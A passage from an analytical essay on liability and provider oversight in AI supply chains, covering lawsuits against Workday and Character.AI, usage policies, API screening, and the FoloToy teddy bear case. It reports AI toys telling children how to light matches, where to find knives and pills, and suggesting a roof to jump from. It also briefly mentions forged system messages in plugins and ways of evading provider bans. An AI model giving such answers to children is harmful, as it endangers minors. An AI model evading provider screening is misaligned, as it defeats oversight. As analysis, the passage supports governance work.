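*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable along with the employers that use its software. Derek Mobley says Workday's hiring software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case continue because Workday might have acted as the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had delegated some of the work of rejecting applicants to the software. In May 2025, the court provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claims. Neither ruling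 decided whether the software discriminated, and neither relieved the employers of their own duties.

The claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* reached furthest up the chain. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. Garcia sued the app's maker and Google, where the app's founders had worked. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including one that Google was liable as a component maker.

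Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable in either of two ways, if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in fitting it into a product that becomes defective as a result. The court held that Google would not be liable merely because the app used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that the app's model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed technology to the app, and that the app could not have run without Google's computing services. At that stage, the court had to accept these allegations as true. Google denied them, and its spokesperson said it had not created "any component part" of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

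The court also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks and characters with human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. A European court may have to make a similar distinction for the painkiller answer.

The ruling is less useful against a model provider that sells the same API to everyone. On a separate claim that Google had knowingly assisted the app's maker, the court stressed that Google had tailored its services to that company. OpenAI doesn't help a dental practice fit its model into a website, so a patient relying on this reasoning would probably have to show that the model itself was defective.

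No jury or appeal court tested the component theory. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several such lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

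### Does liability make the right company careful?

The case for product liability follows Calabresi's argument that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Chatbase can block advice on painkiller doses for every clinic that uses its bot, so making it pay for injuries gives it a reason to block that advice. The patient doesn't have to work out which company was careless, and the companies, which know more about the system, can argue afterwards over how to split the cost.

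Liability gives a maker a financial reason to fix a fault only if victims claim compensation. Suppose a fault costs 2,000 users €150 each, or €300,000 in total, and the maker could fix it for €20,000. If only one user in 100 claims, the maker expects to pay €3,000 and saves money by leaving the fault in place. If the fault instead injures four people, who lose €50,000 each, and half of them sue, the maker expects to pay €100,000, so the fix is worthwhile. Liability is therefore much better at preventing serious injuries than small losses.

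Group claims could narrow the gap, and the Directive lets one person or organisation claim on behalf of several victims. But many small chatbot losses, such as a missed appointment or a wrong price, are purely economic, and the Directive does not cover them, however many people join a claim.

Some companies also can't pay. If a two-person agency has €20,000 and no insurance, a €500,000 claim can't cost it more than €20,000, so it has less reason to prevent the larger loss. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Joint liability helps the patient when a richer company is also liable, but it doesn't make the agency more careful. Compulsory insurance might, because an insurer could charge careless agencies more or refuse to cover them. The Directive doesn't require insurance. It allows, but doesn't oblige, countries to set up special schemes to compensate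 victims when the liable companies are insolvent.

Liability can't replace direct duties such as automatic security updates, because claims may be too small to pursue and defendants may be unable to pay. These problems are a weaker argument against having liability at all, since the new rules mostly target manufacturers, which can make one repair for thousands of sites, and leave a practice that only deploys AI under ordinary negligence law.

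Other companies may also learn little from lawsuits. The European Union's Directive only requires countries to publish final judgments from appeal courts and the highest courts. If the practice's insurer quietly settled the painkiller claim for €9,000, there would be no public judgment, and the maker of the chatbot might never learn about the dose.

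## What can model providers enforce from the top?

The chatbot's maker may never learn about the dangerous painkiller dose, but the conversation passed through the model provider's computers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can screen messages from every business that uses their models, even through layers of plugins and agencies, and can cut off customers who break their rules. OpenAI cut off the maker of a talking teddy bear in November 2025, but only after a consumer group had found the problem.

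### Rules for people who never signed them

A company that accepts OpenAI's *Business Terms* also accepts OpenAI's usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* extends to the end users of any product built on Claude, Anthropic's model. A patient who writes to a Claude-based dental chatbot therefore has to follow a policy they have probably never seen. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require Team and Enterprise customers to tell their users about the policy. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* recommends that integrators using the API make sure their customers understand which uses are permitted.

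The table compares the rules on two sensitive uses in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's policy and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). The date for Anthropic comes from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 20 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 | 23 March 2026 |
| Products that minors use | Allowed, without age-inappropriate content | Allowed, with extra safeguards | Not allowed |
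| Personal medical advice | Needs a licensed professional's involvement where the advice requires a licence | A qualified person must review it first | Not allowed |

These contracts cover the painkiller answer, which the AI Act largely doesn't regulate. Anthropic's policy classes recommending a medicine or dose as a high-risk use, so a dentist would have to review the answer before the patient saw it. A general explanation of how paracetamol works needs no review. Anthropic also requires every chatbot that deals with the public to disclose that it is an AI, whereas the Act doesn't clearly forbid an agency from hiding the notice. But the contracts also cap the model provider's liability, so it has less to lose than its customers when nobody follows the rules.

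Google's rule on minors is harder to follow because it covers services that under-18s are "likely" to use. Read literally, it could bar a family dental practice from running a chatbot on Google's Gemini models, since teenage patients might use it. Many businesses probably break a rule this broad without knowing it, and Google is unlikely to cut them all off.

### From registration to screening

OpenAI used to review applications before the public could use them. According to the changelog in its usage policies, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and on 9 November 2022 it dropped the requirement to register applications. Since then it has relied on automated and manual monitoring. With registration, OpenAI would at least have known that a customer was planning a toy.

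By April 2025 OpenAI had introduced an identity check for API customers. An analyst told IT Brew (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts*, 2025) that the check verifies organisations, not individual users. It could confirm that Chatbase is a real company, but would reveal nothing about the dental practice or its patients.

OpenAI and Anthropic also let customers attach an identifier for the end user to each request. The customer can create one by hashing the user's email address, which produces a code that is always the same for that address but doesn't reveal it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers but doesn't require them, and suggests a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in. Few patients would log in to ask about parking, so a person whom OpenAI blocked could probably continue by opening a new session.

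OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company screens requests to GPT-5 and later models:

1. Software sorts each request by risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
3. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

With identifiers, OpenAI can act against one user instead. It may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, or block the identifier. It currently can't unblock an identifier. OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. Its *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar system for its specialised cybersecurity models.

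A patient's question about paracetamol for toothache would probably trigger none of this, because the screening is designed to detect people seeking dangerous capabilities. Even a justified warning might not help if it goes to an agency that no longer works for the practice, because seven days can easily pass before anyone reads the email.

The model's training is the safeguard that depends least on downstream integrators. When a system prompt doesn't mention medicines or children, the model falls back on its default behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*, its models are trained to refuse requests that sexualise or endanger minors, and this protection applies across its whole platform. *Openai anthropic teen safety chatgpt claude* reports that OpenAI has added four principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, its guidelines for model behaviour.

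A model provider's defaults work well for requests that are dangerous from anyone, but less well when the danger depends on who is asking. For example, telling an adult how to light a match is harmless, but telling a four-year-old is not. The instruction hierarchy can make a model obey a rule against such answers, but somebody has to write that rule first.

### A teddy bear that explained matches

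FoloToy, a Singapore-based company, sold a $99 plush bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it and three other AI toys for its annual toy safety report, published on 13 November 2025. Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes, according to The National (2025). It also told testers where to find knives and pills.

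Soon after the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. PIRG announced the suspension on 14 November, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy withdrew its whole range of AI toys and began a safety audit. In Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI says that its rules cover every developer on its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". Nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI had noticed Kumma through its monitoring before PIRG did.

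The bear was soon back on sale. FoloToy said in a 25 November statement, quoted in Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice*, that it had spent "a full week" on review and testing. PIRG's RJ Cross told Futurism that a week seemed short.

OpenAI seems to have restored FoloToy's access within about two weeks, though the timing is unclear. Futurism found that the web portal where customers choose the bear's model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Must Share News found that FoloToy's website listed Coze, from the Chinese company ByteDance, as the bear's chatbot. Both reports could be right if customers had a choice. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered Futurism's questions, so outsiders don't know what OpenAI checked before it restored access.

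When PIRG retested the Kumma bear in December, the faults had gone, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The suspension may have helped, though FoloToy also had bad publicity to worry about. PIRG meanwhile criticised another toy, a bunny from Alilo, which the company advertised as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

Tests in 2026 found similar faults in other toys. Common Sense Media tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 in January with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and rated the overall risk "Unacceptable" (*AI Toys*, 2026). Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that when a tester asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, the toy suggested a roof or a window and added a reminder to be safe. These tests did not include Kumma, so they can't show whether its repair lasted.

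An outsider who finds such a fault may not know which model provider to tell. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter in which 67 organisations and 42 individuals complain that toy makers disclose too little about the models they use.

In March 2026 PIRG tested how providers screen new customers by signing up as a developer. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a payment card, according to Futurism. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot for a teddy bear on OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms, taking less than 15 minutes on each. Anthropic's question didn't stop PIRG, but it gave Anthropic information about the customer that the other providers lacked. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* adds that PIRG found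 more than two dozen toys on sale online whose sellers claimed to use leading models.

Nearly four months after the suspension, a developer could have started another product like Kumma almost as easily as the original. Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) raised the same gap in a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission that month, noting that OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13.

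### What a model provider can't see

If a toy converts speech to text before calling the model, the model provider loses the child's voice, which is the best clue to the user's age, and has to guess from the words. The provider also can't see the page around a website's chatbot, so it can't tell whether the agency has hidden the AI notice or whether the emergency number beside the chat window is correct. Nor can it see the integrator's database, so OpenAI could have screened every message from Chat & Ask AI without learning that strangers could read them all.

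Agents make this harder. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what model providers, AI system developers and deployers know. For instance, when the dental chatbot books an appointment, OpenAI receives only the text that the practice's server returns. If that text wrongly confirms the booking, OpenAI cannot check it against the practice's diary.

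Model providers' ignorance of how their models are used is partly a choice, though. Neumann and colleagues note that providers don't necessarily know all the applications of their models, but an application's system prompt often reveals its purpose. The prompt for a talking toy bear probably mentions a bear and perhaps a child, and the plugin or toy sends it with every request. OpenAI already uses software to scan requests for weapons research, so it could presumably scan for children's products too and ask those customers what safeguards they use.

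A model provider could also buy the toys and test them, as PIRG did. At Kumma's price, 25 toys would cost about $2,500, plus the testers' time. Anthropic says it periodically audits organisations whose products serve minors, and may suspend those that keep a high violation rate or refuse to add safeguards when asked.

### One key for 7,600 websites

Suspending a company like FoloToy, which makes its own products, affects only that company's products. A chatbot intermediary may use one account for thousands of businesses, such as the roughly 7,600 sites on the most popular plugin that Kaya and colleagues studied. Suspending that account could cut off all of them.

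Suppose all 7,600 practices share one API key, and each site has an invented 1 in 10,000 chance per month of attracting enough misuse to get its key suspended. The monthly risk of suspension would be 0.01% for a practice with its own key, but 1 − 0.9999⁷⁶⁰⁰, or about 53%, for the shared key. A suspension would also take away the chatbots of practices that had no part in the misuse and couldn't have prevented it. Warnings and human review should make this much rarer in practice, but the risk still grows with every customer the intermediary adds.

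A vandal who isn't a customer of anyone in the chain could type questions about nerve agents into a clinic's chatbot every day for a week. If the plugin sends no identifiers, OpenAI's system would count the requests against the account, even if the model refused them all.

Vercel passes its customers' requests on to several model providers. Its guide *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) explains how giving each user an identifier lets the model provider isolate one abusive user. These identifiers don't help against a bad deployer. If a clinic's system prompt tells its bot to recommend doses, each patient has a different identifier, and blocking those identifiers would punish the patients at risk. The model provider would need a second identifier for the clinic's website, which an intermediary could supply because it knows which customer's bot it is running.

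Shared keys can also make a model provider less willing to act. Cutting off FoloToy removed a few toys from the market, but cutting off a large intermediary would break thousands of chatbots, lose the provider a good customer and bring complaints from small deployers, such as dentists, who have never heard of the provider. An intermediary may therefore get more warnings than a toymaker would for the same fault. But it also has more to lose, so it has a strong reason to screen its own customers first.

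### Access that nobody can switch off

A suspended customer can try to regain access through someone else. Anthropic bars banned customers from using another account and bars anyone from reselling or relaying access to Claude without authorisation. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required companies to get approval before giving others direct access to its models. The rule doesn't apply to a company merely because its application uses a model, so it would cover a reseller of raw access but probably not Chatbase.

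Resellers can pass restrictions on to their customers. The May 2026 terms of OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, prohibit customers from using proxies to reach models that are closed to them, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas. Google, by contrast, seems to have loosened its terms. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* from May 2024 barred customers from using Gemini to power another API, but that sentence doesn't appear in the 2026 version.

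People who steal API keys ignore all such terms. Anyone who copies a key like those Ibrahim and colleagues found in app code can call the model under the developer's account, so the model provider attributes the thief's requests to the developer. Suspending the key stops the thief but also disables the developer's app.

A customer can also switch to another model provider. If FoloToy did move Kumma to Coze, OpenAI's suspension led the company to change suppliers, and OpenAI could no longer control what the bear told children. On an intermediary like Chatbase, customers can change models from the settings page. A model provider that enforces its rules strictly may therefore lose the customers who most need oversight.

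Providers have the least control over open-weight models, because they publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. An integrator can run such a model on its own server without an API key, so the provider can't screen its messages or close its account. The provider also can't recall copies that have been downloaded. It can attach a licence that restricts harmful uses, but Jewitt and colleagues found that projects that use a model rarely carry such terms forward.

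Open-weight models are becoming more common in ordinary products. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* describes developers moving easy and medium-difficulty work to much cheaper open models, especially from Chinese companies. They seem to be doing this because of price, not to escape screening. Answering patients' questions about parking for a dental practice is this kind of work. The practice won't run the model itself, but will use an intermediary that rents it from a hosting company, and either company could screen the messages. With open weights, the power to screen often moves one or two links down the chain, to companies that may have less money and expertise for it. That power disappears only when the integrator runs everything itself.

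### Is screening worth what it costs?

Controls set by the model provider protect sites that nobody maintains, which is the best argument for them. Anthropic's and Google's models accept only one system message per request. This limit blocked forged system messages even in plugins whose makers had ignored the researchers' warnings, and shop owners didn't have to install anything. A small deployer is unlikely to buy a content filter, so its site may have none unless the model provider supplies one.

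Critics object that a company that screens everyone also reads everyone's messages. Patients tell a dental chatbot about their medication, and few expect an AI company to check what they write. Google logs paying customers' prompts and replies for a limited period to detect violations. Stable identifiers add to the concern because they can link one person's messages over months, even without a name.

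The intermediary's copy of a conversation is a weak reason for the provider to keep another, since two copies are worse than one. The provider can still do some screening without storing conversations. OpenAI, for example, agrees not to store content from customers with "zero data retention", but its cybersecurity checks still examine their requests and can block a suspicious one immediately. However, a reviewer who investigates a complaint later will have less information.

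Wrongful refusals are harder to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million conversations are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest (invented figures). It would flag 99 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be correct. OpenAI reduces the damage by waiting for repeated high-risk requests before it cuts off access, and it acknowledges that its cybersecurity checks occasionally flag legitimate work.

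Customers can appeal, but the process assumes some technical knowledge. OpenAI asks for the exact safety message, the model, the time and, if available, the request ID. The patient sees only a chatbot that won't answer, and the practice may never hear about it. If the patient was asking about heavy bleeding, the refusal could be dangerous. The plugin maker can prevent this by displaying the practice's emergency number whenever the model returns an error.

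The objection about power has become more concrete in 2026. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). In June the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model over a security problem, and Anthropic restored access worldwide on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. A private company's policy can constrain even an army, and a government that controls the company can cut off access to a model for every business that depends on it. OpenAI and Anthropic can also exempt selected customers from their rules.

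Defenders of provider-set limits can argue that somebody has to decide what a model will do for strangers, and that a published policy with a right of appeal is better than each integrator's private judgement. This argument is convincing for nerve agents and the sexual abuse of children, where hardly any legitimate customer loses anything. It is less convincing for everyday advice about food, medicines or sex, because the right answer depends on who is asking and a few companies would be setting the limits for millions of websites. Customers who dislike a provider's limits can switch to another provider, whether they are an honest clinic affected by a provider's mistake or a careless toymaker avoiding a safeguard.
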